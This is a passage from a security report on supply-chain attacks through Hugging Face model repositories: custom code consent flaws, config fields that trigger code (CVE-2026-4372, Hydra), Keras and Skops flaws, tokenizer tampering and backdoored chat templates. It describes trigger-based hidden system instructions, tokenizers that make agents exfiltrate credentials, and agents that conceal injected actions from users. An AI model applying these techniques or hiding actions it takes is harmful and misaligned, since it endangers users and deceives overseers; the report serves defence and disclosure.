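The last of these particularly affected cautious users, because the people who lost the check were those who download a model and inspect it before loading the local copy.

Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, summarizes the three entries as letting a malicious repository run code on any machine that loads it. This fairly describes the `None.py` flaw in affected versions, but the race also needed luck, and two of Vancir's variants needed a user to choose the attacker's pipeline by name. Zaban and Shani demonstrate the flaws but report no real attacks that used them.

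Zafran told Hugging Face about the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April, moves the consent check to the point where the library imports code from a repository. All the variants must pass through that point, so a file that the earlier stage overlooks can no longer run without permission. Users of older versions remain exposed until they update. Diffusers gets about 7 million downloads a month, but many are automated installations, and the figure doesn't show how many machines still have an old version.

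Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who have already given consent. Transformers records which version of the repository the configuration file came from so that it can fetch the other files from the same one. In some cases it did not use that version for the Python files and fetched the latest ones instead. A reputable publisher, or someone who had stolen the publisher's account, could swap in malicious code and remove it moments later. Transformers printed a warning that the files had changed but ran them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

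An earlier fault let consent for one model affect others. Isotr0py (2025), in *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model*, reports that when a user loaded a text-embedding model from Alibaba with `trust_remote_code=True`, the model's custom code replaced the library's own version of Qwen2 in memory. Any ordinary Qwen2 model the user loaded afterwards ran the custom code, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. In programs that load several models in one session, trusting one publisher therefore had wider effects than the user could have known. The developers merged a fix in June 2025.

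### Whether consent is enough protection

The case for relying on consent is fairly strong for most users. The setting is off by default, and Siddiq and colleagues found no custom code in more than 98% of Hugging Face repositories. The weightless model in the JFrog campaign would have failed to load for anyone who left the setting off. Hugging Face advises people to review the code and its author before turning the setting on, and the error message in diffusers names the file and links to it. On this view, custom model code is no worse than any other software from the internet, and adults can decide whether to install it.

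Users who refuse to run the custom code often have to go without the model. Those who most need to run it want to try a new design, whose code has had little outside scrutiny. A user can read the code, but a model definition may be long and technical, and one harmful line could be in any of the files it imports. Most people will probably look at the publisher's name and download count instead, which doesn't help if someone has hijacked the account.

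Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions of `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch Hub equivalent on developer sites. Many users thought that the setting only let the library load descriptive information about a model, not run code. Others confused it with choosing a version of the repository, or expected it to work the same way everywhere. The discussions show that some users consent without understanding the setting, but not how common this is among users in general, because the sample includes only people who wrote about the setting, often after something had gone wrong.

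Some developers in the discussions refused to turn the setting on, or could not because a leaderboard or hosting service did not allow it. Several worked around this by copying the model's Python files by hand or modifying the library. This may have been safer than turning on the setting if they read the code as they copied it. Otherwise, they ran the same code without the warning and also had a private copy to maintain.

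The `trust_remote_code=True` setting also tends to stay on once a developer has written it into a script. Every later run then allows whatever Python the repository contains at the time, unless the script pins a particular version. The script can therefore run code that has changed since someone reviewed it.

The setting is good at preventing code from running unexpectedly, provided the loader's check works, but it can't distinguish a useful new architecture from a credential stealer. Nobody has measured how often users switch it on, so we don't know how much protection it gives in practice. Many developers in Siddiq and colleagues' sample wanted the libraries to adopt popular custom code so that developers would no longer have to choose whether to enable the setting. Adoption moves code review from each user to the library's maintainers, who are better placed to do it. But it takes time,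 and people who want a new model on release day may still have to run the publisher's Python.

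## Configuration files that end up running code

A configuration file contains no Python, but it can cause Python to run, depending on what the loader does with each value. Transformers uses `vocab_size`, the number of entries in a model's vocabulary, to set the size of a table. If an attacker changes it from 32,000 to another number, the model may fail to load or take up too much memory, but the loader still treats the value only as a number. Other values are names, and the loader has to find what they refer to.

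A name in a plain-text configuration file is fairly safe if the loader looks it up in a fixed list, as vLLM does with the `architectures` field, because an attacker can do little more than pick the wrong entry. A loader that accepts any name is dangerous because Python can import any function on the machine by name. If the loader also accepts the names of hub repositories, it can fetch code that was never on the machine.

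The `auto_map` field is a documented example of this, and `trust_remote_code` guards it. Several other settings had the same power with no guard.

### An attention setting that downloaded code

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that let a `config.json` file download and run untrusted code even when `trust_remote_code` was off. The flaw depended on three design decisions.

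First, Transformers copied almost everything in the configuration file into its settings object. It handled a few known fields individually, then added all the others under whatever names the file gave them. Some of the object's fields were meant only for internal use. Python programmers mark such fields with a leading underscore, but Python does not enforce this convention, so a downloaded file could set them too.

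Second, one of the internal fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for attention, the calculation that relates each piece of a model's input to the others. There are several interchangeable versions of this code because some run faster on particular hardware. The developers had seen part of the risk. Transformers replaced the public version of this setting with the user's own choice when it read a configuration file, and removed the internal version when it saved one. But it did not remove the internal version when reading a file, which is when an attacker's value would arrive.

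Third, Transformers could download attention code from the hub. Version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, added support for kernels, which are Python packages containing optimised code for calculations such as attention. If the attention setting had the form `account/repository`, the library treated it as the address of a kernel. From version 4.56.0, the configuration file could supply this setting, and the library would then download and import the package without asking the user.

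An attacker therefore needed two repositories, one with an ordinary-looking model and one with the malicious package. The model repository could hold genuine safetensors weights and no code, so scanning its files for malicious code would have found nothing. The only sign of the attack was an extra line in `config.json` that looked like a performance setting. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the package also included dummy versions of the functions Transformers expected, so the model loaded without an error.

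The attack worked only if the victim also had the `kernels` package, an optional addition to Transformers. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between 29 August 2025 and 4 March 2026, roughly 35% of all Transformers downloads in that period. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads. Even if every one of those accompanied a vulnerable copy of Transformers, the attack would have worked on only about 0.7% of the vulnerable downloads.

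Pluto Security argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because the package is common on GPU servers with valuable credentials. The risk may be concentrated on such servers, but the requirement must also have reduced the number of machines exposed. The exact number is unknown, since one machine can download a package many times and one download can supply many machines. Weekly downloads of `kernels` rose from about 30,000 to 270,000 over the period, so the exposed group was growing.

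The official record, the CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and does not mention the `kernels` package. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, which is more credible because it traced the vulnerable code to a specific change in 4.56.0. A team that relied on the official record alone would overestimate how many of its machines were at risk.

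Pluto Security proposed a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 (critical), and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8 (high). The record gives the lower score, but its description still includes the word "critical". A note that CISA added on 26 May 2026 lists no known exploitation.

Hugging Face released a fix in Transformers 5.3.0, within ten days of the report. The library now ignores two internal fields by name when it reads a configuration file. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones fails if someone adds a dangerous field and forgets to include it. The library also requires `trust_remote_code=True` before it imports a kernel from anywhere except Hugging Face's official kernel account. This check is the stronger half of the fix because it applies however the kernel's name reached the library. Diffusers adopted a similar arrangement after the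 flaws that Zaban and Shani found.

Users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel fixes without explaining it or giving its severity, and the CVE record appeared 81 days after the release. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions were still downloaded 7 to 8 million times a week, about 23% of the total.

### A configuration file that overrode the user's refusal

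A second Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, could be exploited without the `kernels` package. It involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and relies on another model to find those points. LightGlue's configuration therefore contains a second, nested configuration.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from LightGlue's `config.json` and used it when loading the nested configuration. If the file contained `true`, the publisher's Python ran even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. The dangerous value was a plain true or false rather than a name. It looks as harmless as a vocabulary size, but the loader used it as the user's permission to run code.

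Although LightGlue is a specialised model, a repository that claimed to hold some other kind of model could probably have triggered the same flaw, because the attacker writes the configuration file and can name any architecture in it.

Sources also disagree about which versions this flaw affects. OSV lists only 5.2.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* says that the LightGlue code arrived in 4.53.0 and that 5.5.0 fixed the flaw, although the published range covers everything before 5.5.0. By Red Hat's account, someone who updated to 5.3.0 to fix the kernel flaw was still exposed to this one. Severity scores range from 7.7 to 9.6, mainly because assessors disagree about how difficult the attack is.

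### Function names passed to Hydra

Other libraries give configuration files even more direct control over what runs. Hydra, which Meta maintains, helps researchers manage complicated settings. Its `instantiate` function takes a Python class name and some values from a configuration and creates the corresponding object, so a researcher can replace one part of a network with another by editing a text file. But `instantiate` also accepts the names of ordinary functions and calls them with whatever arguments the file supplies. An attacker who controls the file can name a function that runs Python code and supply the code as its argument.

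Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in January 2026 that three libraries passed unchecked settings from downloaded models to `instantiate`.

The first, NVIDIA's NeMo, is a toolkit for building AI models. A `.nemo` file is an archive that contains a settings file and PyTorch weights, which may include pickles. PyTorch's list of allowed functions should stop an attack through the pickle. NeMo had no such list for the plain text in the settings file, which made that text more dangerous than the pickle. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026, and the flaw appears to have existed since at least 2020.

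NVIDIA's fix, in NeMo 2.3.2, first checks that each name begins with the name of an approved package. This check is not enough by itself, because Python modules often import other modules, so a name can begin with NeMo's own package and still lead to one of Python's operating-system functions. NeMo therefore also imports the object and checks what it is and which module it comes from before using it.

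Uni2TS is a Salesforce library for forecasting how values such as sales or temperatures change over time. It uses only safetensors for weights and reads its settings from `config.json`. Hugging Face's hub library lets developers register a function to decode a particular setting, and Salesforce registered one that called `instantiate`. Someone who republished one of these models with an altered `config.json` could have run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it. The original models had hundreds of thousands of downloads. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025 by adding a list of permitted modules.

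The third library, FlexTok, is the most relevant to the safety of weight files because the harmful text could be inside the safetensors file itself.

### Is a malicious FlexTok file executable?

FlexTok, a tool from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, converts images into codes that a model can process. It loads weights only from safetensors files. When loading a model from Hugging Face, it takes the settings from `config.json`, but it can also read them from the free-form metadata in a safetensors header.

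The safetensors format allows only text in its metadata, so FlexTok's developers stored settings that included lists as text in Python's notation. When FlexTok opened a file, it converted this text back into lists with a function that cannot run code, but then passed the result to `instantiate`, which can run code. A user who avoided pickle and ignored `config.json` could still have run an attacker's code by opening a single safetensors file.

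A malicious FlexTok file is arguably still data-only, even though its notes name a function and give its arguments, and FlexTok calls the function with them. A programmer can write software that treats any text as an instruction, so if that were enough to disqualify a format, no format would be data-only.

A more useful test is what happens when a different program opens the same file. The safetensors library only returns the malicious note in the FlexTok file as text, whereas an ordinary pickle reader calls the functions that a pickle names, because the format requires it to. The FlexTok file is therefore not executable, and the fault was in FlexTok's code.

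This distinction would not have helped a victim, because people open safetensors files with larger programs that may do something else with the contents. Leaving free-form notes out of the format would have closed this route, but FlexTok would still have passed text from `config.json` to the same function.

The developers fixed FlexTok in June 2025 by adding a list of permitted classes. Only EPFL's own models appeared to use the library, with tens of thousands of downloads in total. Unit 42 also notes that Hugging Face shows users which functions a pickle refers to but does not make safetensors metadata as easy to inspect. The scanner from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, flags suspicious Hydra entries in NeMo and safetensors metadata under a rule described in *PAIT EXDIR 101*.

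Hydra's developers have since changed the function itself. They first added a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 showed that an attacker could bypass it by reaching the same functions through another module. Red Hat's *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (2026) records the problem as a flaw in Hydra versions before 1.3.4. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) adds that an attack still requires another program to pass untrusted settings to Hydra. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* warns developers not to rely on the list for security. From version 1.5, developers using Hydra will have to specify what their program may call or explicitly turn the checks off.

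That change could matter for many libraries besides these three. In October 2025 Unit 42 identified more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. A library that uses Hydra isn't necessarily vulnerable, because it may only pass Hydra settings that the library's own developers wrote. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of these libraries pass downloaded settings to Hydra.

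### The search for malicious configuration files

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the Hydra flaws. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) also found very little in a broader search, reported in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*. They collected the names of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories and checked their configuration files for suspicious entries. Their rules flagged 13,091 repositories for settings related to files, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories.

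These numbers mostly reflect how broad the rules were. For the largest group, the researchers compared the repository's name with its `_name_or_path` field, which often records the model someone started from, so a mismatch is normal in a fine-tuned model.

The researchers then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with ConfigScan, a tool that gives a language model the configuration file and a summary of the publisher's instructions. That model looks for possible attacks, and a second model scores its reasoning. ConfigScan identified two repositories as risky and cleared the other 998, and a manual check confirmed these results.

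Both risky repositories were called RagRetriever, and their configuration files referred to unknown repositories. The researchers count them as malicious but don't describe any harmful code that the references led to. One belonged to an account named HuggingWorm, which sounds more like a security demonstration than an attempt to deceive. With only two cases in 1,000, the true rate among flagged repositories could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, even if the sample was random.

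The study also shows why these attacks are difficult to find by looking at configuration files alone. As Ding and colleagues describe them, the rules matched words such as "url" and "file" in the names of settings, and web addresses and file paths in the values. The attention setting in CVE-2026-4372 would have matched none of these. The setting could not yet trigger the attack when the study came out in May 2025, because the vulnerable version of Transformers was released three months later. A configuration file can become dangerous without changing if the library that reads it gains a new feature.

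### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues studied a related problem in formats that store a whole model. They separate these from weights-only formats and also distinguish data-based formats, which describe the model in something like JSON, from code-based ones, which use something like pickle.

| | Whole model | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Data-based | Keras's `.keras`, TensorFlow's SavedModel, Skops, ONNX, XGBoost's JSON | Keras weight files, TensorFlow checkpoints |
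| Code-based | Unrestricted pickle | PyTorch's pickle with `weights_only=True` |

The six flaws they found were in two tools that save whole models as data, Keras with its "safe mode" on and Skops. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Before Skops will load a model, users must review and approve any types in the file that it does not already trust.

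The researchers found the flaws by reading the source code of both tools. They then uploaded a working demonstration of each flaw to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see how its scanners would label it.

| Flaw | What went wrong | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras accepted ordinary Python functions as layers of a network | Unsafe |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own internal functions | No final label |
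| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode when it opened files in its older HDF5 format | Unsafe |
| CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked an object's type but not which part of the object the file requested | Safe |
| CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked one function name and called a different function | Safe |
| CVE-2025-54886 | Skops opened a file as a pickle if it was not in the Skops format | Unsafe |

The first two Keras flaws show how hard it is to restrict a format that can describe so much. The JSON inside a `.keras` file names the module and class for each layer. Keras did little to check that these names referred to layers, so a file could name a function that runs system commands. Keras 3.9 restricted the names to a small set of modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found an attack that used only Keras's own functions. Their file called a function that turned off safe mode, then used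 Keras's loading function to open a second model without protection. In response, the developers further restricted the names to objects designed for saving and blocked several internal functions.

The Skops flaws in the fourth and fifth rows came from a mismatch between what Skops checked and what it did. In one, a file could start with a scikit-learn object that Skops trusted and follow its attributes to Python's built-in functions. In the other, Skops combined two fields into a harmless-looking name for the user to approve, but used only one of them to choose the function. A user who read the list of names before approving it would have seen nothing alarming.

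The remaining two flaws came from support for older formats. Keras accepted the safe mode setting for HDF5 files but ignored it without warning. Skops's tool for writing a model's documentation page switched to unrestricted pickle loading if the model file was not a ZIP archive. Both attacks were simple because the older formats already allowed code.

When the researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers nevertheless extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3. Skops's developers also fixed all three flaws in their library, but users adopt fixes slowly. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9's release in March 2025, the second and third most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

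### How scanners labelled the test files

The researchers uploaded their demonstrations unchanged, several weeks after the flaws became public, so this was not a difficult test of the scanners. Three of the six received the label "Unsafe". For two of the Skops files, Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" and JFrog's reported "not a model", and Hugging Face turned these results into an overall label of "Safe". "Not scanned" would have been accurate, because no scanner on the hub supported the Skops format.

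Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed even the demonstration file that was an ordinary malicious pickle. The file's name ended in `.skops`, and the scanner reported "not a pickle". When the researchers changed the ending to `.pkl`, the scanner flagged it. Hugging Face still labeled the `.skops` file "Unsafe" overall, because the other two companies' scanners caught it and the site displays the most severe result.

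That policy can also flag honest publishers' models. When the researchers uploaded Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing, Hugging Face labelled them "Unsafe". The test used only 11 files, too few to estimate an error rate, and the companies may have improved their scanners since. But it shows that a "Safe" label can mean nobody has checked the file.

### How safety labels affected users

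The same researchers surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had experience loading or sharing models. They saw short scripts that loaded a model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
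|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this increase in comfort is justified, because both settings block common attacks. But people were more comfortable with Keras's safe mode than with PyTorch's restricted loading, although safe mode is meant to protect a much more complicated format. They were also more comfortable with unrestricted pickle in PyTorch than with Keras when safe mode was off. The word "safe" probably explains part of this, since `safe_mode=False` reads like a warning and `weights_only=False` does not. The researchers also suggest that people saw a risk in having to supply the model's code separately, as PyTorch requires.

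Similarly, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so the exact percentages may not apply to practitioners in general.

### Does expressiveness matter more than file format?

Digregorio and colleagues argue that a format's security depends partly on what it can express, whether it stores data or code. A program that can rebuild almost any model must be able to call almost any function, even if the model's description is written in JSON. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

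The flaws in Keras and Skops fit this argument well, as does NeMo, where the text file was a greater risk than the pickle. But the researchers only looked for new flaws in highly expressive formats. They describe ONNX, which limits a model to a fixed set of operations, as having a smaller attack surface, but they did not test this by attacking it. Their study shows that expressive data formats can be dangerous without measuring how much safer the limited ones are.

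The two flaws in PyTorch's restricted reader suggest that the format also matters. A file for that reader can express little more than tensors and simple values, but the reader still has to execute pickle instructions. It is easier to limit what a file can express when its format has no instructions.

The configuration of an ordinary Llama model needs only some numbers, a few simple options and the name of an architecture that the Transformers library already contains. CVE-2026-4372 was dangerous because Transformers accepted fields that the file did not need. A format's risk is therefore better judged by which functions or downloads a file's author can trigger in the program that reads it than by the format's intended purpose.

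Nothing in a plain tensor file should determine what code runs. A safetensors reader chooses each tensor's number type from a short fixed list, and the loader uses the tensor's name only to decide where in the model to put the numbers. Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF for future work, but their argument implies that plain tensor files are among the safest ways to share weights. Their warning that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading applies mainly to formats that rebuild a whole model.

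A GGUF file holds more than tensors, but the architecture it names must already be implemented in the program that loads it. XGBoost's JSON format is similarly limited to the kind of model that XGBoost builds. A Hugging Face repository with safetensors weights is less constrained. Its files together describe a whole model, and `config.json` can do whatever the loader allows. Switching from pickle to safetensors removes the most expressive file from the repository, but users still depend on the loader's developers to limit what the configuration can do.

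## Tokenizers and chat templates that change what goes in and comes out

A chat model's weights process only token IDs, and the chat template and tokenizer convert between those IDs and the conversation. An attacker who edits the template or the tokenizer can therefore choose what the user receives, even if the weights are untouched and no malicious code runs when the model loads. No weight format prevents this, because every chat model needs both components.

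### Code injection through templates

Templates have also let attackers run code, which is a separate problem with a simpler fix. Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language that can access Python's own functions unless the program processing the template restricts it. Llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, imposed no restrictions until 2024, so a GGUF file with a malicious template could run an attacker's Python code even though the format is data-only.

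Patrick Peng disclosed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in May 2024. According to JFrog, it does not affect llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 or later, or other GGUF software such as Ollama. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, process templates in a restricted engine that does not run on Python, so the usual attacks of this kind fail.

Restricting the template language does not stop a template from adding a sentence to the conversation, because templates normally add text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that a system fully patched against CVE-2024-34359 is still exposed to hidden instructions.

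### A toy tokenizer with two words swapped

Suppose a company uses a model to decide who may open a file, and the model's vocabulary has only five entries. An attacker swaps the strings for "allow" and "deny".

| Code | Original string | Altered string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | decision | decision |
| 1 | : | : |
| 2 | allow | deny |
| 3 | deny | allow |
| 4 | (end of reply) | (end of reply) |

A stranger asks for the file, and the model correctly refuses by producing the codes 0, 1, 3 and 4. The tokenizer's original vocabulary maps these codes to "decision: deny", and the company's software keeps the file closed. If the vocabulary has been altered so that the same codes map to "decision: allow", the software opens the file. Comparing the weights with the original publisher's would not reveal the change, because the weights are identical.

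The swap also changes the model's input, and the two errors can cancel out. If the company's policy is "deny strangers", the tokenizer now gives the model code 2, which the model learned as "allow". The model follows the policy it received and produces code 2, which the tokenizer prints as "deny". The swap does more harm when the policy uses other words, such as "strangers may not read this file".

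An attacker can avoid this cancellation by corrupting only the encoding or only the decoding. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example from BERT's vocabulary, where "deny" has the code 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker changes the code for "deny" to 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". Common tokenizer software doesn't check that every string has its own code.

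NVIDIA's scenario assumes the attacker can already write to the repository or the victim's cache, but someone who republishes an altered copy of a model needs no such access. The change is hard to investigate if the company logs only text, because the log would show a correct request and a wrong answer, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

### Attacks that change one string

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, applied the same idea to AI agents. Each of its three demonstrations changed one vocabulary string in `tokenizer.json`.

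The first attack altered web addresses. Microsoft's Phi-4 model has a single code for `://`, which appears in every full web address. Divyanshu extended that string with the address of a proxy, a server between the user and a website. Any link the model wrote then went through the proxy, which could record the request and pass it on.

In the second, the model generated `ls` to list the files in a folder, but the tokenizer replaced it with a command that deleted a settings file, and the agent's software ran that command.

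The third added a tool call, which is structured text a model writes to have other software do something. A list of tool calls ends with a closing bracket, so Divyanshu put an extra call into the bracket's string. Every genuine call then came with a second one. In one version, the extra call sent the machine's passwords and keys to an attacker's server. The server's response contained an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the model followed it.

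These attacks work with safetensors and ONNX models, which commonly use `tokenizer.json`, and with GGUF, which stores the vocabulary in its metadata. They also survive fine-tuning, because further training changes the weights but not the vocabulary. A developer who builds on a tampered model will pass the change on to their users unless they replace the tokenizer with the original publisher's.

Divyanshu gives no success rates and doesn't test how soon users would notice. They might notice quickly, because an altered vocabulary entry can't be set to activate only on a trigger. The altered string appears whenever the model uses that code, in ordinary replies as well as tool calls. In the file-deletion demonstration, the model's report to the user included the deletion command. However, training a model to refuse harmful instructions would not prevent the attack, because the attack does not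 depend on persuading the model to do anything.

### How a template adds hidden instructions

A chat template can hold an attack back until a chosen moment, because it is a program and can test a condition. Fogel and colleagues describe a poisoned template T′ in terms of the original template T, the conversation m, a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π:

- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) = π followed by T(m).
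- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text that the original template would produce, so ordinary testing finds nothing unusual. When the trigger is present, the altered template adds the hidden instruction as a system message, ahead of any instructions from the company that runs the model. Developers train models to give system messages priority over what users write. The user sees only their question and the reply.

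An attacker needs only a text editor and a hub account to put a backdoor in a chat template, whereas training a trigger into the weights requires access to training. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Pillar Security published the idea in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025). *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on chat models that classify text.

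### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, combining a clean or poisoned template with questions that did or did not contain the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

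The models answered an average of 89.6% of the questions correctly with a clean template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the poisoned template and the trigger. The trigger or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a medical doctor instead of a priest.

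Some models followed the hidden instruction more closely than others. Llama 3.1 70B got almost every triggered question wrong, while the Qwen models still answered about a quarter correctly.

In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the reply. The models did so in about 90% of triggered replies when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without both the trigger and the poisoned template. The success rates above 80% given in the paper's summary leave out the encoded version.

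The attack worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs for running models. The researchers compared the programs on only three of the 18 models, but similar results are to be expected because all four programs apply the template before the model's calculations begin.

### More harm when the model can use tools

An agent with tools can do more damage than a chatbot that gives one reader a wrong answer about Tesla's father, which the reader could look up. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with browser-use, a program that lets a model control a web browser. They gave it a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. A pair of labels on the payment form triggered the attack, so the user didn't have to type any particular phrase. In all four runs that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details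 to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached the form.

Their second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for AI agents that write software. The trigger was "make it production ready", a phrase a developer might well use. The agent did the requested work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script into the web page it was building, and didn't mention the link in its explanation. The script ran in the browser of anyone who later opened the page, so the attack could reach people who had never used the model.

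Two benchmarks, totalling 3,868 runs, show more clearly how reliable the attack is. AgentDojo gives agents banking, office, messaging and travel tasks and checks whether they also carry out an attacker's goal. With the trigger present, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's goal in 68.9% of cases, Mistral-8B in 60.9% and Qwen3-8B in 19.2%. Without the trigger, no model exceeded 0.8%.

Agent Security Bench tests whether an agent uses an attacker-supplied tool. Mistral-8B did so in 83% of triggered runs. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, but it also used the attacker's tool in 17.2% of runs with a clean template, so the poisoned template accounts for only about half of its rate.

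Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. In most of the failed attacks, it focused on the user's task or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. Fogel and colleagues therefore don't count its lower attack success rate as a safety feature. They also argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way. Their evidence is a correlation, and they benchmarked only models with at most 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

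Common defences against hidden instructions did little because they check emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. A template puts its instruction among the system messages, which these defences treat as trusted. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even when there was no attack.

### Early surveys of published templates

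Fogel and colleagues uploaded a poisoned Phi-4 model to Hugging Face as a test, and the site's scanners showed no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Because no scanner on the hub looked for poisoned templates, outside researchers had to search for them.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed the 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for the software company Splunk. Hodgkinson read only about the first 20 MB of each file, where the metadata is, and grouped the results until about 50 unique templates remained to inspect, none of which was malicious. The main warning sign was a mismatch between the template a repository displayed and the one inside the GGUF file. The mismatches that Hodgkinson found had ordinary explanations,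 such as a publisher adapting the template for different software.

The clean result is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models, because many models share a template. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. Hodgkinson's grouping may also have merged templates with small differences, which could hide a poisoned template, since it may differ from a clean one by fewer than ten lines. An attacker who poisoned both copies of a template would also create no mismatch.

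A later search did find poisoned templates, though they were probably not real attacks. *c4nary*, the Python package index (PyPI) page for a free scanner, reports a check of 192,032 repositories that Hugging Face users had tagged as GGUF. The scanner analysed 137,698 templates and raised serious alerts on 28 repositories. Of these, 24 contained code injection of a kind that worked on old versions of llama-cpp-python, and appeared to be tests or demonstrations. The other four changed the model's behaviour without running code. In one, a test model, the template inserted a link into the conversation and told the model to make the link look helpful and keep the instruction secret.

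### The Malspark scan of November 2026

A scan by Düzgün's Malspark project on 26 November 2026 produced the first public report of poisoned templates in real attacks on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories scanned were GGUF repositories, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. The five malicious models, from the accounts Mir2k and timdedid, amount to about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories.

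| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two different models | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template acts | Before every reply | When the latest message contains "What is" |
| Intended to run the command | The user | An AI agent |
| Source of the malware | The end of the model file | A website |

Downloads rose from 2,428 to the 2,807 that Faisal cites because people kept downloading the files until Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Nobody knows how many machines the malware infected.

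Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored", which usually means someone has altered a model to refuse fewer requests. These models seldom come from the original developer, so their users are accustomed to downloading from strangers.

### Mir2k: a program in the file and a later trigger

The new account Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. It uploaded one working model that day and another on 24 November. Both had clean templates, but each file already contained the Windows program.

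The program, ollie, was 11.47 MB, most of which was a copy of Tor, software that hides where internet traffic is going. Ollie could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and give the attacker control of the machine. When the computer was idle, it mined cryptocurrency. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that ollie could not read Chrome passwords protected by the browser's newer encryption, and that Windows crashed if anyone tried to end ollie's process.

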